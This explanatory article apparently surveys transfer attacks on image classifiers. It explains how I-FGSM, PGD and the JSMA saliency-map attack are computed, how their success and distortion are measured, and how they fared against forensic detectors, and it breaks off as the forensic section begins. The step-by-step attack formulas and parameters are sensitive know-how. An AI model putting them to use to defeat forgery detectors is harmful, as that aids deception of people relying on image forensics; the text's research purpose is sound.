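# How well gradient and saliency-map attacks transfer between neural networks trained on different data

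## What is a transfer attack, and how is its success measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels in a collection of examples, called the training data. Networks that classify ordinary photographs with high accuracy can still fail on an altered photograph that a person could hardly tell from the original. The problem is older than deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to the text of a spam email could mislead a linear spam filter.

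Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input built to mislead one network also misleads another. According to *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), Szegedy and colleagues first examined this effect in 2013 on images of handwritten digits, and their tests included networks trained on separate parts of the data. Later work on networks with different training data repeatedly uses two attacks, the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which changes almost every pixel slightly, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels strongly.

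Suppose a website runs a network that labels photographs of animals. An attacker wants it to mislabel a photograph of a dog that it currently labels correctly. The attacker cannot look inside the website's network, so they train or download another network for the same task, alter the photograph until that network mislabels it, and upload the result. The attacker's network is the source network, which many papers call the "surrogate" or "substitute". The website's network is the target network, or "victim". The attack has transferred if the website also mislabels the altered photograph.

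*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses a strict version of the transfer attack, in which the attacker cannot query the target network or adapt to its answers. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish transfer attacks, which need no interaction with the target, from other attacks on hidden networks, which use the target's output scores or only its labels.

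### What the attacker may lack

Biggio and Roli divide what an attacker may know into four parts: the training data, the features the system reads from an input, the learning algorithm, and the trained weights. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four. For the animal website, this would mean having a copy of the network. Testing an attack under this assumption shows the defender's worst case.

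Limited knowledge means that the attacker has only some of the items. Biggio and Roli write that the attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but has neither the training data nor the weights. The attacker then, they say, collects replacement data from a similar source. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) gives the examples of capturing network traffic while the classifier is running and gathering legitimate and spam emails from elsewhere.

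An attacker with zero knowledge would have none of the items, but Biggio and Roli doubt that the term fits any real attack. Anyone who attacks the animal website knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on photographs of animals, even if they haven't seen any of those photographs. Such an attacker uses a substitute for every item.

An attacker may not know an image network's architecture, training data or weights. The architecture is the number, type and order of the network's layers. An attacker may guess it correctly, since many developers start from a standard public design. The training data may be private even when the architecture is public. The weights depend on both the architecture and the data, and also on chance, because training normally begins from random values, so two networks with the same architecture and data will still differ.

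Before the website's network receives a photograph, other software may shrink it and crop its edges by amounts the attacker does not know. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that many earlier experiments had skipped this preprocessing and fed the adversarial images straight into the target. When they restored each target's own preprocessing, the targets' average accuracy on one set of I-FGSM images rose from 86.16% to 87.79%, which removed about one error in eight. A test that leaves preprocessing out therefore slightly overstates the attack's success.

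### Three kinds of transfer

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (Barni, Kallas and colleagues, 2018) classifies transfer by what differs between the source and target networks. In cross-training transfer, the networks share an architecture but were trained on different data, as when an attacker knows the website's architecture but collects their own animal photographs. In cross-model transfer, they were trained on the same data but have different architectures, as when an attacker has the website's photographs but guesses at its architecture. In cross-model-and-training transfer, both the data and the architecture differ.

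The security literature has abbreviations for the same situations but uses them inconsistently. "LK-SD", limited knowledge with surrogate data, corresponds to cross-training transfer. "LK-SL", limited knowledge with surrogate learners, has two meanings. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), the LK-SL attacker knows the training data and lacks only the algorithm, which makes the attack cross-model transfer. Biggio and Roli's LK-SL attacker also lacks the training data, which makes it cross-model-and-training transfer. Comparing LK-SL results therefore requires checking which definition each paper uses.

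Most published transfer rates concern cross-model transfer. Li and colleagues observe that, with few exceptions, recent methods are tested assuming the attacker has either the target's training data or a source network trained on the same dataset, and they make the same assumption in their own benchmark. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise recommends that defenders start from a source network as similar as possible to the defended one and trained on the same data. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it makes the high transfer rates in this literature weak evidence about an attacker who has to collect their own data.

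An attack can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives the dog any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the label the attacker chose, such as "cat". Liu and colleagues built adversarial images on each of five networks for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested them on the other four. The untargeted images misled the other networks in 61% to 95% of cases, but the targeted images produced the chosen label in only 0% to 4%. With just two classes, as in detectors that sort images into "edited" and "unedited", the distinction disappears because the only wrong label is also the only possible target, as Yuan, He and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples* (2017). The success rates that follow are untargeted unless stated otherwise.

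### Success rates

The usual attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that a network misclassifies. It needs a separate value for each network. Take *N* images that both networks label correctly before the attack, and build an adversarial version of each on the source. Let *S* be the number that the source then mislabels, *T* the number that the target mislabels, and *B* the number that both mislabel. Three rates follow:

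Attack success rate on the source = *S* / *N*

Attack success rate on the target = *T* / *N*

Conditional transfer rate = *B* / *S*

The conditional rate excludes images on which the attack failed against the source network. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls it the "fooling rate", and *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) calls it the "untargeted transfer rate". However, the survey's glossary also uses "fooling rate" for the percentage of images that the target misclassifies, which is *T* / *N* rather than *B* / *S*.

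Suppose that, in a test with 500 adversarial images, 490 fool the source and 54 of those 490 also fool the target. The success rate on the source is 490/500, or 98%, and the conditional transfer rate is 54/490, or 11.0%. The success rate on the target also depends on the ten images that failed on the source. It ranges from 54/500, or 10.8%, if none of them fools the target, to 64/500, or 12.8%, if all ten do.

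The choice of rate hardly matters here because the attack nearly always works on the source, but it matters a great deal when the attack is weaker. If only 100 of the 500 images had fooled the source, and the same 54 had also fooled the target, the conditional rate would be 54%, while the success rate on the target could be as low as 10.8%. The conditional rate is more relevant to an attacker who can discard failures before uploading anything, while the success rate on the target is more relevant to someone estimating the damage from the whole batch.

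A high success rate on the source network is a poor predictor of success on other networks. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM images built on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, fooled that network 99.6% of the time. On seven other networks with ordinary training, the success rate was between 7.5%, for a vision transformer, and 36.5%, for the older convolutional network VGG-16.

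The precision of a measured success rate depends on the number of attempts. With 54 successes in 490 attempts, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points either way. Liu and colleagues used 100 images, so a rate of 20% in their tables has a margin of about 8 points. The difference they found between untargeted and targeted transfer is too large to be explained by sampling error, but small differences between pairs of networks may not be.

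### Measuring the size of the change

A success rate means little without the distortion, which is the size of the change to the input. Image studies commonly measure distortion in three ways. Pixel values here are whole grey levels from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

The mean absolute change is the average, over all pixels, of how far each pixel moved in either direction. The largest change is the distance moved by the pixel that moved most; papers often write it as the L-infinity norm. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, starts from the root mean square deviation (RMSD): square each pixel's change, average the squares, and take the square root. Then

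PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / RMSD),

in decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and every tenfold reduction in the RMSD adds 20 dB.

Suppose that an attack moves every pixel by exactly 2.55 grey levels, some up and some down. The mean absolute change, the largest change and the RMSD are then all 2.55. Since 255/2.55 = 100 and log₁₀(100) = 2, the PSNR is 40 dB. The same calculation puts the settings of different experiments on one scale:

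| Change to every pixel, in grey levels | PSNR | Experiment with a similar setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.255 | 60.0 dB | Weaker I-FGSM attack of Barni and colleagues |
| 2.55 | 40.0 dB | Stronger I-FGSM attack of Barni and colleagues |
| 8 | 30.1 dB | Upper limit in the benchmark of Li and colleagues |
| 16 | 24.0 dB | Upper limit in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues |

Under a limit of 8 or 16, the actual PSNR is usually somewhat higher because not every pixel changes by the full amount. Even so, the upper limit in the 2026 benchmark is more than six times the change in the stronger forensic attack. A low transfer rate in forensics and a high one on everyday photographs may partly reflect this difference.

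No single measure is enough to compare I-FGSM, which spreads its change thinly over many pixels, with JSMA, which concentrates it in a few. If a sparse attack changes 20 pixels in a 128 by 128 patch by 58 grey levels each, the mean absolute change is 0.07, about a thirty-sixth of the 2.55 in the uniform case. The largest change is 58, almost 23 times as big as in the uniform case, and the PSNR is 42 dB, close to the uniform attack's 40. The sparse attack is therefore much gentler by mean change, much harsher by largest change and about the same by PSNR.

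### What can make a success rate misleading

A target network makes mistakes even without an attack, and counting those mistakes as successes makes the attack look more effective than it is. If the animal website mislabels 30% of ordinary photographs, this careless count gives a 30% success rate even when the attacker changed nothing. Out of 500 photographs, the website would get 150 wrong before any attack. If the attack then made it mislabel 35 of the remaining 350 and left the other errors in place, the raw error rate would be 37%, although the attack had worked on only 10% of the photographs that the website originally labeled correctly.

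The remedy is to test only images that both networks label correctly before the attack. Liu and colleagues chose 100 images that all five of their networks classified correctly, and Li and colleagues did the same with 5,000 images and ten networks. Images that ten networks all get right are probably easier than average, so the resulting rates may understate how often an attack works on difficult ones. Filtering this way also ties the image set to a particular list of networks, so Li and colleagues preferred to report the targets' accuracy, which would let others add networks later.

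Two attacks can be compared fairly only if they distort images by similar amounts. If one attack changes pixels by 16 levels and another by 2, the first may transfer better simply because its changes are larger. Liu and colleagues therefore tuned two different attacks to nearly the same RMSD, about 23, before comparing them. They also found that images with an RMSD below 2 fooled their source network but transferred poorly. Minimal-distortion attacks stop as soon as they fool the source network, so a low transfer rate for such an attack doesn't show how well a somewhat larger change would have transferred. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, clipped three attacks to the same maximum change and compared the results using SSIM, an index of how similar two images look.

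Attacks should be matched on the total size of the change to an image, not only on the largest change to any one pixel. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) capped the change per pixel at 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and made the total change as large as that cap allowed, without using explicit gradient information. Four commercial image services misclassified the altered images at average rates between 16.5% (Amazon) and 39.1% (Google), higher than many proper attacks achieved under the same cap. Transfer followed the total size of the change, measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares), rather than the largest change to any one pixel.

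Those results also show why a transfer test needs random noise as a control. Some of the damage may come from disturbing the image at all, rather than from what the attacker learned from the source. If random noise of equal size fools the target on 6% of images and the attack fools it on 11%, only about 5 percentage points can be credited to the attack. Liu and colleagues ran such a control with Gaussian noise and found the noise significantly less effective than their attacks, which supports their claim that the adversarial images transferred. Later studies of medical networks also use noise controls.

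The random noise used as a control should match the attack in number of attempts and in sparsity. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) drew 2,000 random perturbations, scaled them to the size of the smallest successful attack on each image, and repeated the test at two, five and ten times that size. It counted an image as susceptible if even one of the 2,000 changed its label. This is a demanding test of a network's stability, but it would overstate the effect of noise in a comparison with transfer, where the attacker gets one attempt per image. For a sparse attack such as JSMA, the noise should change the same number of pixels by the same amounts, with the pixels chosen at random. Noise spread evenly over the whole image, with a mean change of 0.07 grey levels, would be rounded away when the image was saved.

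Rounding can erase an attack when the adversarial image is saved. Attack software usually treats pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels. If an attack moves each pixel by 0.255 levels, a value of 100 becomes 100.255 or 99.745. Rounding to the nearest whole number returns both to 100, which restores the original image. Truncation drops the decimals and gives 100 and 99, so every darkened pixel moves by a full level. *DMS* (2024) chooses the direction of rounding from the gradient, which indicates which way to move a pixel to help the attack.

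Rounding matters more when the distortion is small. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) noted that it rarely affects an attack that changes pixel values by 10%, but they could not ignore it for their own, much smaller changes, so they counted successes only after rounding. Attacks that stop just past the border between two classes are especially vulnerable to rounding. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that it sometimes moved such images back into the correct class. A transfer test should therefore round the images before measuring success on both networks. Otherwise *S* will include images that no longer fool even the source once they are saved to a file. Barni and colleagues repeated their forensic tests with rounded images and found that rounding mainly weakened the attack on the source and had little effect on transfer.

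## How do the iterative gradient attack and the saliency-map attack work?

Both attacks use derivatives of the source network, which measure how much its output would rise or fall if any number in its calculations changed slightly. Training software computes derivatives to adjust the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses derivatives to change the image's pixels. In I-FGSM, the derivatives determine whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, while JSMA uses them to select a few pixels to change.

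### The loss gradient and the one-step attack

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the most probable class becomes the predicted label. The loss, written J(x, y), measures how badly the network does on input x when the correct label is y. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. For a photograph of a dog, the loss is 0.11 if the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1.

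The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, has one entry per pixel. A positive entry means brightening the pixel would increase the loss, and a negative entry means darkening it would. Backpropagation computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

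x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so pixels with gradients of 0.3 and 0.0001 both become brighter by ε.

Using only the gradient's sign and ignoring its size is the best choice when the only limit is on the largest change to any pixel. In a linear network, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so each pixel contributes most when it moves the full allowed distance ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If there are n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, the score changes by ε × m × n.

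Suppose an image has 16,384 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, and ε is 0.01. The attack then changes the score by 1.64. If the pixels moved by the same distance in random directions, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical change would be 0.013, or 128 times smaller. This is why random noise does so much less damage than an attack of equal size. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the same reasoning to apply.

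Their experiments supported this. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 gave a simple one-layer classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network an error rate of 89.4%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. These changes are large, since 0.25 corresponds to about 64 grey levels. For MNIST, the researchers argued that they were acceptable because almost all the pixels are either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits. They also used ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store, to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, gave to one image.

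*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also describes the fast gradient value method, a variant that moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient instead of using only the gradient's sign.

### Repeating the step

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide further away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recalculated the gradient after each one:

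x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = Clip{xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y))}

Here α is the size of one step, and ε is the limit on the total change to each pixel. Clip moves any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8, a pixel that started at grey level 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that started at 250 must stay between 242 and 255, since 255 is white, the brightest possible value. A pixel that gets brighter in one step can get darker in the next if the gradient changes sign.

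Kurakin and colleagues called the iterative gradient attack the basic iterative method (BIM), also known as I-FGSM. They used steps of one grey level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. That is enough for a pixel to reach its limit even if it changes direction once or twice.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the one-step attack (FGSM) with the iterative attack on the Inception v3 network, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest values of ε, but larger values added little until ε passed 32. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate of about 63% to 69% under FGSM for ε between 2 and 32. The iterative attack did more damage than FGSM when ε was below 48, but larger values did not make it stronger. Kurakin and colleagues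 suggest that a large single step mainly destroys the content of the image, whereas small steps find finer changes that mislead the network and leave the image recognisable.

An attacker can also use either attack to target a chosen label. The attacker calculates the loss for that label and subtracts the sign of its gradient instead of adding it, which makes the label more probable.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is almost the same attack. *Torchattacks* (2020), the description of a software library, credits it to Madry and colleagues (2017) and gives these formulas:

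x₀ = x + a random change between −ε and ε for each pixel

xₖ₊₁ = Π{xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y))}

Π is projection, which moves an image to the nearest point within the permitted distance of the original. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, projection is the same as clipping, so the only real difference between PGD and I-FGSM is PGD's random start. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) treats PGD without a random start as the classic iterative attack. PGD can also use a limit on the L2 norm, which requires a different projection.

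A random start helps because a search that follows the gradient can get stuck. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* uses several random starting points in one of its attacks for this reason. An attacker can run PGD several times on one photograph and keep the best result, whereas I-FGSM on a fixed network gives the same image every time.

### Running to a fixed budget or stopping early

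Researchers use the name I-FGSM for two procedures that produce different images. Kurakin and colleagues ran a fixed number of steps, even if the network's prediction had already changed. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), the attack stops at the first image that the network misclassifies.

In the animal example, the early-stopping version might end when the source network's probability for "dog" drops from 0.9 to 0.45 and "cat" becomes more likely. The fixed-budget version would continue and might push the probability of "dog" below 0.001. The early-stopping image lies just across the source network's boundary between the two classes, so a target network with a slightly different boundary may still label it correctly.

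In their forensic experiments, Barni and colleagues stopped the attack early and tried a series of step sizes up to 0.1 of the pixel range. They allowed at most ten steps for each size and kept the one that fooled the source network with the least distortion. The sizes were spaced 0.001 apart in their "weaker" attack and 0.01 apart in their "stronger" one, and this spacing was also the smallest step the attack could take.

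With a spacing of 0.01, one step moves a pixel by 2.55 grey levels, which was also the average largest change in the attacked images. This suggests that the search rarely went beyond its smallest step. If so, a single step was usually enough to fool the source network, and the stronger attack was in practice close to one-step FGSM. It was stronger because the search could not try a smaller step, not because the attacker deliberately pushed past the border.

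### How JSMA chooses pixels

I-FGSM needs the derivatives of only the loss, while JSMA needs the derivative of each class's output with respect to each pixel. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) arranged these derivatives in a table called the Jacobian. The entry ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the network's output for class j changes as pixel i gets brighter. MNIST has 784 pixels per image and ten digit classes, so the Jacobian for an image has 7,840 entries.

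Papernot and colleagues illustrated the idea with a small network they trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 increased the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative was large in this narrow region and small elsewhere, so it showed where a small change would have a large effect.

The original JSMA is a targeted attack. For a chosen class t, such as "cat", the saliency map gives each pixel i a score:

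S(i) = 0, if ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0

S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, otherwise

The conditions on the first line reject a pixel if brightening it would lower the output for "cat" or raise the total output for all the other classes. Any other pixel gets a high score if brightening it strongly raises the output for "cat", strongly lowers the total for the other classes, or does some of each. To darken pixels, the attacker reverses both conditions.

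Very few single pixels pass both tests, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs of pixels, in which one pixel can make up for a weakness in the other. For each pair, they added the two derivatives for the target class to get α, and added the derivatives for all the other classes to get β. The attack selects the pair with the largest −α × β among those with α above zero and β below zero.

The attack repeats the following steps:

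1. Calculate the Jacobian for the current image.
2. Find the pair of pixels with the highest score.
3. Change both pixels by an amount θ.
4. Remove from the search any pixel that has reached black or white.
5. Stop if the network now gives the target label, if the attack has reached its limit on changed pixels, or if no usable pixels remain.

The search is greedy, so it takes the best available pair each time and never undoes a choice. With θ = 1, a selected pixel turns white in one step and leaves the search. A smaller θ lets the attack change the same pixel more than once. Barni and colleagues used θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.1, with at most seven changes per pixel and at most 2,000 iterations.

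Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. They tried to make it classify each of 30,000 MNIST images as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. With θ = 1 and a limit of 14.5% of the pixels, 97.10% of the attempts succeeded. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. Darkening pixels succeeded less often, in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

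The changes were easy to see but seldom prevented people from reading the digit. In an online test, participants correctly identified 95.3% of the unaltered digits and about 90% of those in which the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels. Beyond that level, their accuracy fell to 71%. The 97.10% success rate is for the source network, to which the attacker had full access. Even with that access, the rate was hard to achieve because each attempt had to produce one particular wrong digit.

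### A worked example with three classes

Suppose that a tiny network sorts images into "dog", "cat" and "horse", and that the current logits are 3.0, 2.5 and 0. The label is "dog" and the attacker wants "cat". The image has four pixels, and the Jacobian contains these derivatives of the logits:

| Pixel | Dog | Cat | Horse | Dog + horse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
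| 2 | −1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 (other classes rise) |
| 3 | −4 | −1 | −1 | −5 | 0 (cat falls) |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

Pixel 1 has the highest individual score, but the attack scores pixels in pairs. Pixels 1 and 4 together have α = 3 and β = −5, for a score of 15. Pixels 2 and 3 have α = 5 − 1 = 4 and β = 1 − 5 = −4, for a score of 16, the highest of the six pairs. The attack therefore selects pixels 2 and 3, although both failed the individual test.

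If θ = 0.1 and the derivatives stay constant over such a short distance, "cat" rises by 0.4 to 2.9, "dog" falls by 0.5 to 2.5, and "horse" rises by 0.1. The label is now "cat", so the attack stops after one iteration.

Brightening pixel 2 alone would also have worked, raising "cat" to 3.0 and lowering "dog" to 2.9. The saliency map ruled out this pixel because brightening it also raises "horse", even though "horse" was far too low to affect the label. Adding up the logits of all the other classes gives an irrelevant class as much weight as the main rival.

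### What changes when the outputs are probabilities

The result changes if the Jacobian uses softmax probabilities instead of logits. In the same example, the derivatives of the probability of "cat" are 1.12, 1.36, 0.66 and 0.48 for pixels 1 to 4. Pixel 2 now ranks first because softmax gives little weight to changes in the improbable class "horse".

For two classes, the formula becomes much simpler. Let Fₜ be the probability of the target class and Fₒ the probability of the original class. Since they add up to 1,

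Fₒ = 1 − Fₜ, and therefore ∂Fₒ/∂xᵢ = −∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ

Any change that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so the two conditions in the saliency map become a single condition: the derivative of the target class must not be negative. For every pixel that meets it,

S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |−∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ| = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ)²

The pixel with the largest squared derivative also has the largest derivative. If JSMA selects one pixel at a time, it is therefore a greedy gradient attack that changes the most influential pixel, recalculates the gradient and repeats. If it selects pairs, the best pair is the two pixels with the largest derivatives.

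The same simplification holds for any number of softmax outputs. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, the derivatives for the other classes add up to −∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ. But JSMA and I-FGSM use the same gradient, up to a positive factor, only when there are two classes. The loss is then −log(1 − Fₜ), and its derivative for pixel i is (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) / (1 − Fₜ). The divisor is the same positive number for every pixel, so the derivatives of the loss and the target probability rank the pixels identically. On a two-class detector, the attacks therefore differ only in how they use this ranking. I-FGSM moves every pixel by an equal amount, and JSMA moves the highest-ranked pixels.

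Unlike probabilities, logits do not have to add up to a fixed total. If brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 3 and the other class's logit by 1, the pixel helps the attacker, but the saliency map rejects it. Papernot and colleagues took their derivatives from the layer before the softmax and noted that the map's conditions matter because the values in that layer do not add up to 1. They preferred this layer because the softmax produced extreme derivatives that made the map less accurate.

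Later descriptions disagree about who used logits and who used probabilities. According to Carlini and Wagner, the original attack used logits, but its inventors switched to probabilities when they tested a defence called defensive distillation. Papernot and colleagues' own description agrees. Yuan and colleagues attribute the switch to probabilities to Carlini and Wagner, whereas Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, credit Carlini and Wagner with the logit version. The forensic study does not specify which version it used, so the two-class simplification may not describe its attack exactly.

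The choice between probabilities and logits greatly affects how many input features the attack changes. Wiyatno and Xu ran both versions on the same networks, and each time counted only the target class that was easiest to reach. The probability version changed an average of 17.9 features on MNIST and 15.5 on CIFAR-10, while the logit version changed 52.0 and 42.2. Both versions succeeded on 100% of images.

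The probability version of the attack stops working when a network is extremely confident, because the derivatives of the probabilities then shrink almost to zero. Defensive distillation trains networks to be this confident. Against such networks, the probability version succeeded on only 0.1% of MNIST images and 4.5% of CIFAR-10 images. The logit version still succeeded on every image, so the defence had shrunk the gradient used by the probability version without making the network harder to fool.

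### Variants without a fixed target

Most transfer tests count any wrong label as a success, so choosing a target class can restrict the attack unnecessarily. Wiyatno and Xu proposed a non-targeted version, NT-JSMA, which looks for pixels that lower the network's output for the correct class instead of raising its output for a chosen wrong one. It typically needed one or two more iterations than the original attack did when aimed at its easiest target. Their second version, M-JSMA, evaluates every class and both directions of change at each iteration and picks the pixel pair with the highest score.

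A smaller step size θ makes M-JSMA change more pixels but lowers the L2 norm of the overall change. When M-JSMA could move an MNIST pixel all the way to black or white at once, it changed 14.9 pixels on average, with an L2 norm of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on the change to any pixel, it changed 31.5 pixels on average, with an L2 norm of 1.71.

### The shape of the changes

Barni and colleagues' measurements show how differently the two attacks alter an image. The source network here is a detector that decides whether someone has resized a grey-scale patch of 128 by 128 pixels, and the changes are in grey levels:

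| Attack on the source network | Mean change | Largest change | PSNR | Success on source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, weaker | 0.26 | 0.27 | 58.5 dB | 100% |
| I-FGSM, stronger | 2.53 | 2.55 | 40.0 dB | 100% |
| JSMA, θ = 0.01 | 0.04 | 15.09 | 55.0 dB | 99% |
| JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 0.07 | 58.32 | 46.0 dB | 100% |

The mean and largest pixel changes are almost equal for I-FGSM, so it changed nearly every pixel by the same amount. JSMA's largest change is hundreds of times its mean change, so it must have left most pixels unchanged.

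The figures also show that JSMA changed some pixels repeatedly. With θ = 0.01, one change moves a pixel by at most 2.55 grey levels, and seven changes by at most 17.85. The largest total change to a pixel averaged 15.09 grey levels, or about six changes. The limit of seven changes per pixel therefore probably kept the attack from altering some pixels more.

Each attack is efficient by a different measure of distortion. In a linear network, moving every pixel by the same amount changes the output most when the largest change to any pixel is capped, while moving only the pixels with the largest weights changes it most when the mean change is capped. This explains how JSMA with θ = 0.1 could fool the detector with such a small mean change.

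### Why JSMA is slow on large images

I-FGSM needs one backward pass per step and usually takes 10 or 20 steps. JSMA needs more computation per iteration, and this increases steeply with image size. Papernot and colleagues could attack an MNIST image in less than a second, but Yuan and colleagues describe the method as very slow.

Most of the difficulty comes from comparing pairs of pixels. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs, and a forensic patch of 128 by 128 pixels has about 134 million. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values if each colour channel counts separately, or 11.3 billion pairs. Storing one four-byte score for each pair would take about 45 gigabytes. A full Jacobian adds more computation because it needs a separate backward pass for every class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

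*FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a faster method that avoids the full Jacobian and the pair search. It calculates one gradient for lowering the current class's score and another for raising the scores of the alternatives. It scales the two gradients to comparable sizes, gives extra weight to the first and adds them. The attack then ignores pixels with little influence and changes the most influential ones individually.

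The method also looks for an easy wrong label by trying several of the most probable alternative classes and stopping at the first success. It usually tries up to the square root of the number of classes, or about 32 for ImageNet. Gao and colleagues calculate that the computation JSMA needs grows with M² × N, where M is the number of pixels and N the number of classes, while FastJSMA's grows with M × √N. Doubling an image's width and height would therefore multiply JSMA's computation by 16 and FastJSMA's by only four.

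They tested the attacks on ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and allowed changes to 8 pixels in the small CIFAR images and 196 in the ImageNet photographs. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Times are per image, in thousandths of a second:

| Images | Attack | Success on source | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Non-targeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 0.34 |
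| CIFAR-100 | Non-targeted JSMA | 43.87% | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | Non-targeted JSMA | ran out of memory | – |
| ImageNet | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 7.9 |

FastJSMA was about 35 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 81 times faster on CIFAR-100, with almost the same success rates. Changing the same number of randomly chosen pixels fooled the network on only 7.55% of CIFAR-10 images and 2.97% of ImageNet images, so the choice of pixels mattered. Gao and colleagues describe the limits of 8 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 196 for ImageNet as both about 0.78% of the image, but 196 out of 50,176 is 0.39%, so the ImageNet test was stricter than they state.

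Weighted JSMA, an older variant, gives less weight to improbable classes, which addresses the problem with "horse" in the worked example. It had a higher success rate than FastJSMA on CIFAR-10, at 51.56%, but took 8.6 milliseconds per image.

FastJSMA's formula approximates the original saliency map, although Gao and colleagues call the two mathematically equivalent. JSMA multiplies two quantities and rejects pixels that fail either condition, whereas FastJSMA adds two gradients, so the attacks can select different pixels even if their success rates are similar.

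Much of the original computation can also be avoided without approximation. For a fixed target class, JSMA needs only the gradient of the target's output and the gradient of the sum of the other outputs, which takes two backward passes regardless of the number of classes. If the outputs are softmax probabilities, one gradient is enough, and the best pair is always the two pixels with the largest derivatives. The speed-ups in the table are therefore relative to a straightforward implementation of JSMA, not the fastest possible one.

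Gao and colleagues say their experiments cover transferability, but they report no transfer results. All their success rates are for the network that supplied the gradients. FastJSMA makes saliency-map attacks practical on large photographs, but they did not test whether its images fool networks trained on different data.

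## What happened when both attacks were tried between mismatched forensic networks?

Image forensics is the study of where a photograph came from and whether someone has altered it. Pasting an object into a picture usually involves other operations, such as resizing or smoothing, which leave faint patterns among neighbouring pixels that a network can learn to recognise. Forgers have a motive to attack such a network but seldom have a copy of it.

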